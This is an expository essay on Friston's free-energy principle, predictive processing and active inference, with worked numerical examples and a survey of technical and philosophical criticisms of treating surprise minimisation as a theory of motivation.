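# Surprise minimisation as an account of agency, and whether surprise must be minimised to the limit

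## What do surprise, free energy and prediction error mean?

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the free-energy principle to describe what brains, and perhaps all living things, have in common. According to the principle, a system that stays in existence behaves as if it were minimising a quantity called variational free energy, and so keeps its sensory input close to what is probable for a system of its kind. Predictive processing is a related family of theories specifically about the brain. Its supporters think that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the mismatch between the prediction and the actual input. Psychiatrists have used these ideas to model hallucinations, and philosophers have used them to explain perception and action. Some go further and treat them as a theory of motivation, on which everything an agent does is ultimately a way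 of reducing surprise.

"Surprise" is a technical term here, and much of the argument about the theory turns on its definition.

### Surprisal and entropy

If a model gives an observation *o* the probability p(o), the surprisal of *o* is −log p(o). With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An outcome of probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, an outcome of probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and an outcome that the model treats as certain has none. Surprisal uses a logarithm so that the surprisals of independent events add up. For example, three heads in a row from a fair coin have probability 1/8 and a surprisal of 3 bits, one for each toss. Most writers on free energy use natural logarithms instead, whose unit is the nat. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

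Surprise in this technical sense measures how improbable an outcome is, not how someone feels about it. If you toss a fair coin twenty times, the exact sequence has a surprisal of 20 bits, a chance of less than one in a million, yet hardly anyone watching will be startled. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, a mathematical review, blame the word "surprise" for a good deal of confusion and write "surprisal" throughout. Psychologists mostly mean something else by surprise. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, report wide agreement that it is an emotion that arises when what happens does not match what someone expected. They also describe a second formal measure, "Bayesian surprise", which tracks how far an observation shifts the observer's beliefs. An onlooker who already knows that the coin is fair learns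 nothing about it from the sequence, so the Bayesian surprise is zero while the surprisal is 20 bits. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of that name, points out that people often welcome a pleasant surprise. Surprisal does not depend on whether an outcome is welcome, so a gift and an equally improbable bill have the same surprisal.

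Surprisal also depends on the model. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a fish, which is almost always in water. Being surrounded by water has low surprisal under a model of how fish live and high surprisal under a model of how people live.

Entropy is average surprisal, calculated by multiplying the surprisal of each outcome the model allows by its probability and adding up the results. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because tails has a high surprisal of 3.3 bits but seldom comes up. If an animal's surprisal stays low over the long run, its sensory states have low entropy, meaning that they keep returning to a small part of the range they might have covered.

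### Generative models and free energy

The model is a generative model, a joint probability distribution over observations and the hidden states of the world that produce them, which the agent can't access directly. It combines a prior, p(s), which gives the probability of each hidden state *s* before any observation, with a likelihood, p(o|s), which gives the probability of each observation *o* in each state. *An active inference theory of wine tasting and expertise* (Lyons and Gottfried, 2026) gives an example. An expert taster's model links Chablis from a cool year to citrus aromas and Chablis from a hot year to ripe pineapple, while a novice's model might contain little more than the idea that Chardonnay is crisp and dry. Perception uses such a model in reverse, so the expert infers the vintage from the aroma.

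Bayes' rule gives the correct way to run it backwards. The probability of a hidden state after the observation, known as the posterior, is

p(s|o) = p(o|s) p(s) / p(o).

The denominator, p(o), is hard to compute because the agent has to add up the probability of the observation over every hidden state that might have produced it. Thirty yes-or-no features of the world already give more than a billion combinations, and if the states are continuous, the sum becomes an integral that may have no exact solution. Surprisal also depends on p(o), so an agent that cannot compute p(o) can work out neither the posterior nor how surprising its input is.

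Variational free energy is a way round this. The agent holds some belief q(s) about the hidden states, possibly a poor one, and the free energy of that belief, given the observation, is

F = −ln p(o) + D(q(s) ‖ p(s|o)).

The first term is the surprisal. The second is the divergence of the agent's belief from the correct posterior, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence or relative entropy. For each hidden state, the calculation divides the belief's probability by the posterior's and takes the logarithm. It then averages the results, weighted by the belief's probabilities. The divergence is zero when belief and posterior agree and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than surprisal and equals it only when the two agree.

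So far this looks like no progress, since the formula contains both of the quantities that the agent could not compute. But the posterior multiplied by p(o) is just the joint probability p(s,o), and with that substitution the formula becomes

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s,o)].

The agent now has access to everything on the right-hand side: its own belief, its generative model, and the observation it has just made. It can try different beliefs and keep whichever lowers F. The name "free energy" comes from physics, where Helmholtz's free energy has an analogous form, but F measures information, not energy.

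### A worked example

*Free energy* (Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff 2022), a guide to the subject for philosophers, explains the calculation with an example about a cat. A slightly simplified version includes every quantity. The cat is equally likely to be in the kitchen or the bedroom. In the kitchen it meows with probability 0.8 and otherwise purrs; in the bedroom it meows with probability 0.2. Its owner, in another room, hears a meow.

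The joint probability of "kitchen and meow" is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and that of "bedroom and meow" is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The probability of a meow is their sum, 0.5, so its surprisal is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats. The correct posterior is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the kitchen and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the bedroom.

If the owner ignores the meow and keeps a 50/50 belief, the free energy is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.916 nats. This exceeds the surprisal by 0.223 nats, which is the divergence of the 50/50 belief from the correct one. If the owner moves to the correct 80/20 belief, the free energy becomes 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1). Both ratios are 2, so the free energy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which equals the surprisal because the divergence is now zero.

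Mann and colleagues split free energy in a second way, which explains why the best belief lies where it does. One part penalises a belief for departing from the prior, and the other penalises it for failing to explain the observation. The first part is usually called complexity, and the second is the negative of accuracy.

| Belief (kitchen / bedroom) | Penalty for departing from the prior | Penalty for failing to explain the meow | Free energy (nats) |
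|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.193 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.916 |

In this case, jumping to the conclusion that the cat must be in the kitchen results in exactly as much free energy as ignoring the meow.

The owner cannot lower free energy any further by thinking about where the cat is. Perception can lower free energy only as far as the surprisal, which depends on the observation and the generative model but not on the belief q(s). Buckley and colleagues also point out that revising beliefs gives the organism an estimate of its surprisal but does not reduce the surprisal itself. To reduce it, the agent must change either its input or its model.

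In the example so far, changing the input would not lower surprisal, since a purr also has probability 0.5. But suppose that over some months the owner learns that the cat spends nine-tenths of its time in the kitchen. This changes the generative model, not just the owner's belief about where the cat is now. A meow then has probability 0.74 and a surprisal of 0.301 nats, while a purr has probability 0.26 and a surprisal of 1.347 nats. Action can now lower surprisal too, so an owner who cared only about low surprisal would try to keep the cat meowing.

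Mann and colleagues are not satisfied with the usual reasons for replacing surprisal with free energy. The argument from intractable sums has force for models with very many or continuous states, but they find no clear justification for supposing that organisms use continuous ones. They add that being an upper bound on surprisal does little to recommend free energy, because surprisal plus any non-negative quantity is also an upper bound. The algebra above gives a partial answer to this second complaint. An agent can calculate this bound from what it has, and the belief that makes the bound tightest is also the correct one. That makes free energy a sensible choice for an engineer, but the algebra cannot show whether organisms use it.

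### Prediction errors

Free energy as defined so far is a formula over probability distributions, which is not obviously something a network of neurons could evaluate. Buckley and colleagues bring it closer to biology by making simplifying assumptions, including that all the noise in the model follows a bell curve and that the agent's belief is sharply peaked around a single best estimate. Free energy then reduces, apart from terms that do not depend on the estimate, to half the sum of squared prediction errors, each divided by its variance. A prediction error is the difference between what the agent predicted and what it received.

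Suppose someone expects a room to be at 20 degrees, their skin signals 24, and the expectation and the signal each have a variance of 1. Each estimate of the temperature is scored by half the sum of its squared errors, and a lower score is better. An estimate of 20 has an error of 0 against the expectation and 4 against the senses, so it scores 8. An estimate of 24 reverses these errors and also scores 8. An estimate of 22 has an error of 2 against each and scores 4, the lowest possible. If the person has more confidence in the signal than in the expectation (a higher precision), the best estimate moves towards 24.

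Predictive coding is a hypothesis about how the brain might do this on a large scale. In this hypothesis, the sensory parts of the cortex are arranged in levels. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and sends the prediction down, and the lower level sends back only the part of its activity that the prediction missed. The higher level adjusts its estimate to reduce this error, and all levels do this at the same time. Over longer periods, the same errors alter the connections between levels, which improves later predictions. In *The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026), pyramidal cells near the surface of the cortex send the errors up and deeper ones send the predictions down, though Friston and Parr call this assignment of cells speculative.

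Prediction error and free energy are therefore closely related but not the same. Friston and Parr say that precision-weighted prediction errors are the gradients of free energy, meaning that they indicate which way to move an estimate to lower free energy, but only under the bell-curve assumption. Looser usage is common. The primer *Vanilla PP for Philosophers* equates free energy, on most predictive-processing accounts, with the long-term average of prediction error. The textbook that Lundh reviews treats surprise, entropy, uncertainty, prediction error and free energy as descriptions of a single objective, though it notes that the relations between them can be confusing. The looser usage is harmless for many purposes, but it matters for a theory of motivation, because an agent can lower its free energy by improving its beliefs without making its input any less surprising.

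### Origins and scope

The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued in the 1860s that perception is unconscious inference, in which we see whatever would have to be there to produce the impression on our nerves. Predictive coding began separately, in the 1950s, as a way for engineers to compress signals by transmitting only what the receiver could not predict. Neuroscientists applied it to the retina in the 1980s, and in 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published the model of the visual cortex that most later work builds on. They trained a small hierarchical network on patches of natural images. Guided only by prediction error, its first level learned to detect edges and bars, and its second level learned to detect combinations of them. Free energy entered the theory from machine learning, where Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and others had used it in the 1990s to train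 networks they named Helmholtz machines. Friston combined these ideas in a theory of cortical responses in 2005, named the principle in "A free energy principle for the brain" in 2006, and asked in a much-cited 2010 review whether it might be a unified theory of the brain.

The scope of the free-energy principle has since grown, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) now applies it to anything that persists as the kind of thing it is, including rocks, trees and societies. In this general form the principle is a piece of mathematics. Its defenders grant that no experiment could refute it, though experiments can refute particular models built with it.

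Active inference is a narrower account that applies to agents. It holds that perception and action serve the same end. An agent can revise its beliefs to fit its input, or act so that its input fits its predictions. Proponents score plans, whose results lie in the future, using a related quantity called expected free energy. Using active inference as a model doesn't require believing that agents literally perform its calculations. Lyons and Gottfried, for example, use it to model wine tasters but deny that the tasters or their brains literally perform them.

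Predictive processing is a family of claims about brains. The philosopher Andy Clark popularised the term in 2013. Friston and Parr explain that he wanted a term broad enough to include action, which "predictive coding" seemed to leave out, but without the larger commitments of the free-energy principle. Because predictive processing concerns mechanisms, it could be false of the brain even if every theorem about free energy were sound.

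Not everyone keeps to these boundaries. Sprevak (2024), in *Predictive coding I*, notes that "predictive processing" and "free energy minimisation" are sometimes other names for predictive coding. The *predictive processing* entry on the online forum LessWrong restricts the label to perception and treats active inference as the more general theory, whereas *An Introduction to Predictive Processing Models of Perception and Decision‐Making* counts active inference as one theory within the predictive-processing framework. Clark's usage has the advantage of separating a hypothesis about neurons from a principle about everything that lasts.

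### The strong reading

Someone could accept that the brain predicts its input, and even that free energy is a good way to describe how it does so, without concluding anything about what people fundamentally want. On the strong reading, reducing the surprise of one's own input is the basic drive, and all other motivation, from hunger to ambition, follows from it. Hohwy comes close to this in *The Neural Organ Explains the Mind*, which describes minimising prediction error as the brain's job and maps both perception and action onto it. The best-known objection is that an agent with such a drive ought to shut itself in a dark, silent room where nothing unexpected ever happens.

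That objection assumes that a drive to reduce surprise is a drive to reduce it as far as possible, and this assumption needs its own argument. The owner in the earlier example has learned that the cat is mostly in the kitchen. If the cat keeps behaving as the model predicts, the owner hears a purr about a quarter of the time, and the average surprisal is 0.573 nats, down from 0.693. To reach the lowest average this model allows, 0.301 nats, the owner would have to arrange never to hear a purr. If the owner then came to expect only meows, the average would fall to zero. Learning where the cat spends its time is sensible and lowers surprisal, but it is much less clear that an owner with a reason to learn this also has a reason to stop the purring.

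## Is minimising surprise a goal, a brain process or a description of what survives?

Writers on the free-energy principle make at least four different claims under that name, and evidence for one need not support the others. The strong reading owes much of its authority to the principle, but even if everything that lasts can be described as minimising surprise, it need not follow that people ultimately seek less surprise.

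### Four claims under one name

The most general claim is the mathematical one. In an interview published in 2018, Friston compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) stated it more precisely in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, writing that anything that reaches a nonequilibrium steady state "can be construed as performing an elemental sort of Bayesian inference". Such a state is a stable pattern that depends on a continuing flow of matter or energy, as a candle flame or a living cell does. The word "construed" makes this a claim about how an observer may describe a thing. Some defenders even describe the temperature of a rock as an inference about the temperature of the air.

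The claim about neurons is narrower. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is scathing about the principle in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), but he accepts a version of this claim. He thinks that the human cortex, together with the thalamus, explicitly predicts its input and learns from its errors. Someone who sees a ball fall expects it to bounce. If it lands with a thud, they will expect a thud the next time. Byrnes points out that neuroscientists with no interest in the principle also support this idea.

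Friston also talks about surprise reduction as a psychological drive. In the same interview, Friston said that in a dark room "we would turn on the lights", because doing so resolves uncertainty. The interviewers suggested that people might be happiest with moderate uncertainty, as with a puzzle that looks confusing at first but has a hidden order. Friston disagreed and said that minimising "expected free energy, expected surprise or uncertainty" explains all such cases. But these quantities are not obviously the same. Turning on the light reduces someone's uncertainty about the room, but if it reveals a burglar, the observation has a very high surprisal. People are also selective about which uncertainties they resolve. Hardly anyone counts the tiles on a station floor, for example, even though they don't know how many there are.

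The most ambitious claim, made by the philosopher William Ratoff, is that it is a mistake to treat an agent's goals as separate from its intelligence, because human goals consist in minimising prediction error. Beren Millidge, who has worked on the mathematics of active inference, disputes this in *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022), arguing that an agent can have almost any goal and that this is why advanced AI is dangerous.

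A related proposal comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values. It describes the brain as a hierarchy of control systems, each of which compares its input with a set point. A small error produces a good signal and a large error a bad one, and "good" and "bad" are names for how these signals feel. To desire something is to notice a large error and act to reduce it. Proponents hope that researchers could then read people's values from their brains instead of guessing them from behaviour.

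The proposal met several objections. Engineers who train agents by reward often add a reward for reaching unpredictable states, because otherwise the agents explore too little. Evolution may have produced a similar incentive. Any competent agent that knows its environment will also look as if it seeks predictability, whatever it values. A man who orders the same curry every Friday may just like that curry. Predictions and wants also affect planning differently. Wanting the last train to run gives you a reason to find out what a taxi costs, but you make no other arrangements if you predict that the train will run.

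Another objection was that if a control system can't revise its "prediction" and can only change the world to fit it, "set point" or "goal" seems a better word. The proposal's author accepted this and was happy to talk about set points instead. I think this gives up most of what was distinctive about the proposal. The idea that people have set points is already familiar from physiology, and it leaves open what the set points are and why people have those and not others.

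### The argument from persistence

The mathematical claim began as an argument about staying alive. An animal can survive in only a few of the physically possible combinations of body temperature, heart rate and blood sugar. If its temperature were spread evenly over time across eight bands, the entropy of its temperature would be 3 bits. But a healthy animal might spend nine-tenths of its time in one band and divide the rest evenly among the other seven, which would reduce the entropy to about 0.75 bits.

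Entropy is average surprisal, so the animal's temperature also has a low average surprisal over the long run. An animal that did something to keep its surprisal low would stay within its few survivable states, and so an animal that stays within them behaves as if it were keeping its surprisal low. Variational free energy is never lower than surprisal, so keeping free energy low would have the same effect. Hence living things act as if they minimised free energy. (The argument shows at most that surprisal stays low, which is weaker than showing that it gets as low as it can.)

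The probabilities in this argument are a record of where the animal spends its time, and the animal need not have access to that record. In the previous section, surprisal was relative to a generative model that the agent uses, such as the owner's model of the cat. The two kinds of surprisal can differ. If a man expects a catastrophe every morning but leads a quiet life, his observations have low surprisal relative to his actual history and high surprisal relative to his own model. To apply the argument to the man's mind, one has to show that his model matches the statistics of his life.

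According to *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021), Friston made this informal argument mathematical by using tools from the physics of randomly fluctuating systems to write a system's motion as a descent on surprisal. Friston and colleagues present the result in two steps.

First, they define a thing by its boundary. A Markov blanket is a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside statistically. Once you know the blanket states, learning about the inside tells you nothing more about the outside. For a bacterium the blanket might be the cell membrane and the fibres just beneath it. Some blanket states are sensory, which the inside does not influence, and others are active, which the outside does not influence. Friston and colleagues also assume a steady state, so that the long-run probability p(x)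 of each state *x* does not change. They can then write the average motion of the system as

f(x) = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ(x), where ℑ(x) = −ln p(x).

The gradient ∇ℑ points in the direction in which surprisal rises most steeply. The term with Γ, the strength of the random fluctuations, pushes the system the opposite way, towards more probable states. The term with Q makes the system circulate among states without settling.

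As a one-dimensional example, suppose that body temperature drifts back towards 37 degrees at an hourly rate of half its deviation, so that at 38 degrees it falls by half a degree an hour. If random jolts of strength Γ = 0.05 also disturb it, the temperature settles into a bell curve around 37 with a variance of 0.1. At 38 degrees, surprisal then rises by 10 nats per degree. Multiplying this by Γ, as the formula requires, gives a fall of half a degree an hour, which is the drift we started with. The temperature does descend its surprisal, but that surprisal is calculated from the bell curve, which the drift and the jolts produced. The calculation doesn't show whether a brain, a thermostat or a draught brings the temperature back.

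The second step introduces belief. Each state of the blanket corresponds to an average internal state and to a probability distribution over external states. Friston and colleagues pair the two, so that each average internal state stands for a distribution. They can then describe a change in the internal state as an update of a belief about the outside world.

Each assumption is a substantive condition that a physical system might fail to meet. The steady-state assumption is odd for animals, which grow, age and die. Over a long enough period, any animal is dead for most of the time. The assumption is more plausible for an adult over a few weeks. The blanket also has to screen off the inside from the outside, and the pairing of internal with external states has to be smooth.

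### Does a principle about everything explain anything in particular?

Byrnes argues that even if all the assumptions hold, we learn nothing from the principle about any particular creature, because it is a tautology. That is not in itself a fault, since Noether's theorem, which derives conservation laws from the symmetries of physical laws, is a tautology in the same sense, and physicists can hardly avoid using it. But whatever follows from the free-energy principle also follows from its premises, which for Byrnes amount to something like "it's a thing with homeostasis and bodily integrity". We can therefore test a claim that the principle implies that organisms do something by trying to imagine a counterexample, a very simple thing that keeps its body together and doesn't do it.

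The free energy principle cannot show that a given creature learns a model of its environment, although Friston's supporters sometimes write that organisms learn one in order to minimise free energy. Biologists have to study the creature to find out whether it learns. An organism that evolved in a perfectly uniform, unchanging environment would have no use for machinery that learns about its surroundings, and might well have none, but the principle would still apply to it. By the same reasoning, the principle cannot show that a given creature has a particular motive.

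Byrnes also objects that describing different systems as predicting hides important differences between them. Take an old-fashioned thermostat, in which a metal coil bends with the temperature and switches on a heater. In active-inference terms, it "predicts" a constant temperature and makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the coil is sticky, or if two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater starts. Anyone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback device can work this out quickly, but thinking of it as a predictor doesn't help. A weather-forecasting supercomputer, by contrast, produces a signal that its designers have optimised to match a later one. If both the thermostat and the supercomputer are predicting, the word no longer identifies the special thing that the cortex can do.

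Roman Leventov's *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) answers these points one by one. Leventov values the principle as a general vocabulary for describing agents, especially when we don't yet know how future AI systems will work. Leventov argues that describing an agent in terms of rewards is no more natural than describing it in terms of active inference. If a lizard moves between sun and shade, both descriptions are hypotheses about its brain, and on Leventov's account active inference is the more general because it includes one form of reward learning as a special case. Leventov also cites an experiment in which Kagan and colleagues connected neurons in a dish to the video game Pong, using feedback designed with ideas from active inference, and reported apparent learning within five minutes.

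The experiment is evidence that the principle can suggest something worth trying. It isn't evidence for the principle itself, which would have been just as true of the neurons if they had failed to learn. The result supports an additional, refutable hypothesis about how neurons respond to feedback.

Leventov then concedes that the free-energy principle is not a theory of agency, because it relates the inside of a system to what is outside it at the same time and does not cover beliefs about the future. Active inference is a theory of agency, but only because it adds preferences about the future and a tendency to act on them. Leventov thinks much of the literature "papers over" this transition, and prefers to say that the principle inspired active inference. If that is right, defenders of the strong reading have to argue for these additions, because they cannot derive them from the fact that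 organisms persist.

Some of Friston's supporters readily accept that the principle is a tautology. They see it as a definition, part of an attempt to state in the language of physics what a thing is, and eventually what an agent is and what it is for matter to have a belief. Mathematicians once thought it obvious that every property defines a set, until Russell's paradox showed that this was inconsistent. Our ordinary notion of belief might hide a similar problem. I think this is the best defence of the project. But a definition has to draw useful distinctions, and one that counts rocks as making inferences doesn't yet distinguish agents from everything else.

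Millidge's earlier *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) suggests judging a principle by the advances it leads to. The principle of least action unified most of classical mechanics and helped physicists discover truths they would have struggled to find without it. By that standard, the free-energy principle still has a good deal to prove. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) tries to connect the free-energy principle to a theory of consciousness, but it too identifies the principle's generality as the main criticism of it. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a recent preprint, accuses Friston's followers of "rebranding tautology as insight".

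### What the technical critics found

Calling the principle a tautology assumes that its mathematics works, which several critics dispute. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examined Friston's early derivation line by line. They found that different papers give non-equivalent definitions of the Markov blanket. They also gave counterexamples to a central result, the free energy lemma, as Friston originally stated it, but they did not conclude that the general idea was hopeless.

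They point out that even if the inside and outside of a system affect each other only through a boundary, knowing the state of the boundary doesn't necessarily make them independent. It can even make them dependent when they were almost independent before. For example, the temperature of a thin wall might always be halfway between that of a room and that of the street. If you know only that the room is at 20 degrees, you know little about the street. But if you also know that the wall is at 15 degrees, the street must be at 10.

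Friston and colleagues replied that, of the critics' observations, "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They agreed that an absence of direct influence does not guarantee a blanket, and that a blanket does not guarantee an absence of direct influence. They explained that the principle applies only where both conditions hold, which early papers had not made explicit. The counterexamples therefore fall outside its scope. This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but it also restricts the principle from anything with a boundary to systems of a certain mathematical form, and leaves open how many real things have that form.

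Aguilera and colleagues tested whether the required conditions hold in the simplest systems to which the principle could apply, where every influence is weak and proportional to its cause. Even in these systems, the conditions held only in a very narrow range of cases, in which a system and its surroundings affect each other symmetrically. Organisms seldom have such a symmetrical relationship with their surroundings. For example, the sugar in a pond affects a bacterium much more than the bacterium affects the pond. The study does not cover systems with strong or nonlinear influences, but the group expects the conditions to be even harder to meet there.

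Aguilera and colleagues also found a problem that remains even when the conditions hold. The equations describe an average over many possible histories, while an individual organism has only one. They compare this to saying that a population's behaviour maximises, on average, the number of genes it passes on, which may be true but is little help in predicting what a particular animal will do next. In one of their examples, a system spirals towards a resting point while the average flow, calculated for a given state of the boundary, points away from it.

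In their reply, *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted that the critics had identified a real ambiguity in how earlier papers described the movement of a system's most likely state. But they maintained that the critics had misunderstood how surprisal relates to free energy, particularly where each reaches its minimum. Later versions of the theory describe whole paths through time and, as Leventov notes, no longer need a steady state. Objections to the older mathematics may not apply to these versions.

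Researchers also disagree about what sort of thing a Markov blanket is. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term for a feature of statistical models that modellers use to identify which variables they can ignore. Bruineberg and colleagues argued in 2022 that Friston's followers start with this statistical notion but end up treating the blanket as a physical boundary between an organism and the world. Raja and colleagues worry that a scientist can draw a blanket around almost anything after the fact and then redescribe its behaviour as inference. In *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, a commentary on Bruineberg's paper, Gomez-Marin warns that in trying to understand everything in principle "we may explain nothing in practice". In *Living models or life modelled?* (2020), van Es recommends treating the models as instruments that scientists use, without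 assuming that organisms use them too.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) reject this criticism in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, arguing that the accusation of confusing a map with its territory is itself a fallacy. They see the principle as a scientist's map of systems that behave as though they had maps of their own. But that description leaves open whether the organism contains anything that functions as a map, which was the critics' question.

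More recent work has turned from whether blankets exist to how to find them. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the criticisms to an earlier focus on fixed boundaries. Flames and organisms exchange matter with their surroundings and have moving edges, so the paper uses blankets that can move with them. This may well help to identify objects in complicated data, but identifying an object does not establish whether it has goals or what they are.

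The most direct test is in Pearson (2026), *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that react and diffuse. With suitable settings, it produces spots that grow, divide, compete for a chemical they consume, and die. The spots make a good test case because they look a little like microbes and their equations are completely known. Pearson took about 96,000 snapshots of individual spots and measured how strongly the concentration inside each one depended on the concentration just outside. The dependence was 0.075 nats, where zero would mean no dependence.

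A blanket should bring this figure close to zero, but when Pearson took account of the flow of chemicals across the boundary, the dependence rose to 0.130 nats. The flow depends on the difference between the two sides, so it behaves like the temperature of the wall in the example above. Using the concentrations at the boundary still left 0.061 nats. A thick band of the surrounding fluid, about as wide as the spot's radius, reduced the dependence to almost nothing. But when Pearson drew circles of the same size in places where there was no spot, a thinner band was enough. Diffusion produces this kind of screening anywhere in the fluid, so it does not distinguish a spot from the fluid beside it.

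Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose as a spot approached division and fell when the spot split. But it closely tracked a much simpler measure of how far the spot had departed from a typical shape, and the equations that drive the spots contain no beliefs or estimates. So one can compute a well-behaved free energy for a system that infers nothing. The test covers one model and a handful of possible blankets at single moments in time, so it doesn't rule out a blanket. Still, the results show why neither a blanket nor a sensible-looking free energy is good evidence of a mind.

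### Whether anything matters to the system

When a spot in Pearson's simulation runs short of its chemical fuel, it disappears. We can say that its surprisal rose and that it then failed to stay within its usual states, but it would be strange to say that this was bad for the spot. A mouse that runs short of food is different, because hunger matters to the mouse and changes how it treats everything around it.

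In a 2022 paper on artificial agency, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese called this gap the problem of meaning. Living things are sensitive to what is relevant in their situation, and engineers have found this sensitivity hard to build into machines. The paper's answer draws on enactivism, a view of the mind that starts from how an organism maintains itself. An organism must continually rebuild its own body or die, so certain things are good or bad for it, and it can come to care about them. Habits and skills may work similarly once they become patterns that an animal acts to sustain.

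They think enactivists need the mathematics of the free-energy principle to make their ideas precise, and that the principle needs enactivism to explain why anything matters to a system. Others doubt the two can be combined. Aguilera and colleagues see a basic conflict, because enactivists hold that an organism makes sense of its world through its particular history, and an average over many histories leaves that particular history out.

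Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese may be too hopeful about the combination, but I think they are right that low surprisal is not enough to make things matter to an organism. A stone on a hillside may stay within a narrow range of states for ten thousand years, with a lower average surprisal than any animal. If low surprisal were enough, things should matter more to the stone than to a mouse.

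## How does a prediction lead to an action?

Unlike a stone, a mouse has to act to stay in its usual states, for example by finding food and keeping warm. According to active inference, the mouse's brain moves its body by predicting the sensations a movement would produce, and the body then acts so that the prediction comes true.

### Two ways to remove a mismatch

*Action Is Enabled by Systematic Misrepresentations* (Wiese, 2017) gives the example of someone reaching for a pencil. The brain predicts how the arm will look and feel as it stretches across the table. But the arm hasn't moved yet, so the prediction conflicts with the signals from the eyes, muscles and joints. The brain can remove the conflict either by dropping the prediction and registering that the arm is still, or by holding on to the prediction until the arm moves and the signals match it.

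The prediction and the sensory signals are each weighted by their precision. If the signals have the higher precision, the prediction changes and the arm stays where it is. If the prediction does, it lasts long enough for the arm to move and fulfil it.

Hermann Lotze proposed in 1852 that thinking of a movement can cause it, and William James proposed another version of the idea in 1890. Psychologists now call it the ideomotor theory. The theory has to explain why people can imagine raising an arm without raising it, and Wiese thinks active inference provides the explanation. In Wiese's account, when someone only imagines a movement or watches another person make it, the brain gives little precision to errors about the position of their own muscles, so those errors don't trigger the muscles. Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, mention the opposite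 case of the Ouija board, where people push the pointer without meaning to because they strongly expect it to move.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that an animal's brain predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees and receives a signal of 35. The signal has a precision of 1. The belief that minimises free energy is an average of the two temperatures, weighted by their precisions:

belief = (prior precision × 37 + signal precision × 35) / (prior precision + signal precision).

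If the prior precision is 9, the belief settles at 36.8 degrees, which is 1.8 degrees above the signal. Multiplying this difference by the signal's precision of 1 gives a precision-weighted error of 1.8. That error pushes the animal to act, perhaps by shivering or moving into the sun. If the prior precision is only 0.1, the belief settles at 35.18 degrees and the weighted error is 0.18, so the push to act is a tenth as strong.

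| Precision of the prediction | Precision of the signal | Belief (degrees) | Push towards warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 36.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 36.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 35.2 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 9 | 36.0 | 9.0 |

The first three rows differ only in how confident the animal is in its prediction. It is equally cold in each and predicts the same temperature. A prediction leads to action only while the evidence has not fully revised it, because once the belief has fallen to 35, there is no error left for action to remove.

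Perception reduces the free energy by revising the belief, and action reduces what remains. In these cases, the free energy is half the sum of the precision-weighted squared errors. Before the belief changes, it is 2 whether the prior precision is 9 or 0.1. When the prior precision is 9, revising the belief lowers it only to 1.8, which leaves most of the reduction to action. When the prior precision is 0.1, revising the belief lowers it to 0.18, which leaves very little to action. The values 1.8 and 0.18 equal the pushes in the table only because the prediction and the signal are two degrees apart. As the animal with the precise prediction warms up, the push falls to 0.9 at 36 degrees and disappears at 37.

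The last row of the table is less intuitive. A more precise signal moves the belief closer to the evidence, but it also makes the push stronger because the remaining error counts for more. To act, the animal has to hold its prediction against the evidence of its senses while still giving that evidence some weight. If the signal had no precision, the belief would stay at 37 and the push would be zero, so the animal could freeze without doing anything about it.

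Buckley and colleagues simulated an agent that lives on a line with a heat source at one point. The agent's model contains the false assumption that its temperature drifts towards 4 by itself. At first its temperature is 20 and it cannot move. Because it has equal confidence in its model and its senses, its estimate of the temperature settles between 4 and 20. When the researchers allow it to move, it travels away from the heat until it senses a temperature of 4, which matches its prediction. But they also had to build in a rule for how movement changes the temperature the agent senses, because the prediction of 4 could not by itself determine which way the agent should go.

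### How reflexes carry out a prediction

In the theory, such a rule for the muscles comes from reflexes already in the spinal cord. These reflexes correct the length of a muscle, as when a doctor taps a knee and the leg kicks. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, propose that the motor cortex uses these reflexes by sending down predictions about proprioception, the sense of the body's own position and movement. They noticed that the nerve fibres descending from the motor cortex resemble the backward connections in the visual cortex, which in predictive coding carry predictions. This resemblance would be odd if the fibres carried commands that drive the muscles directly.

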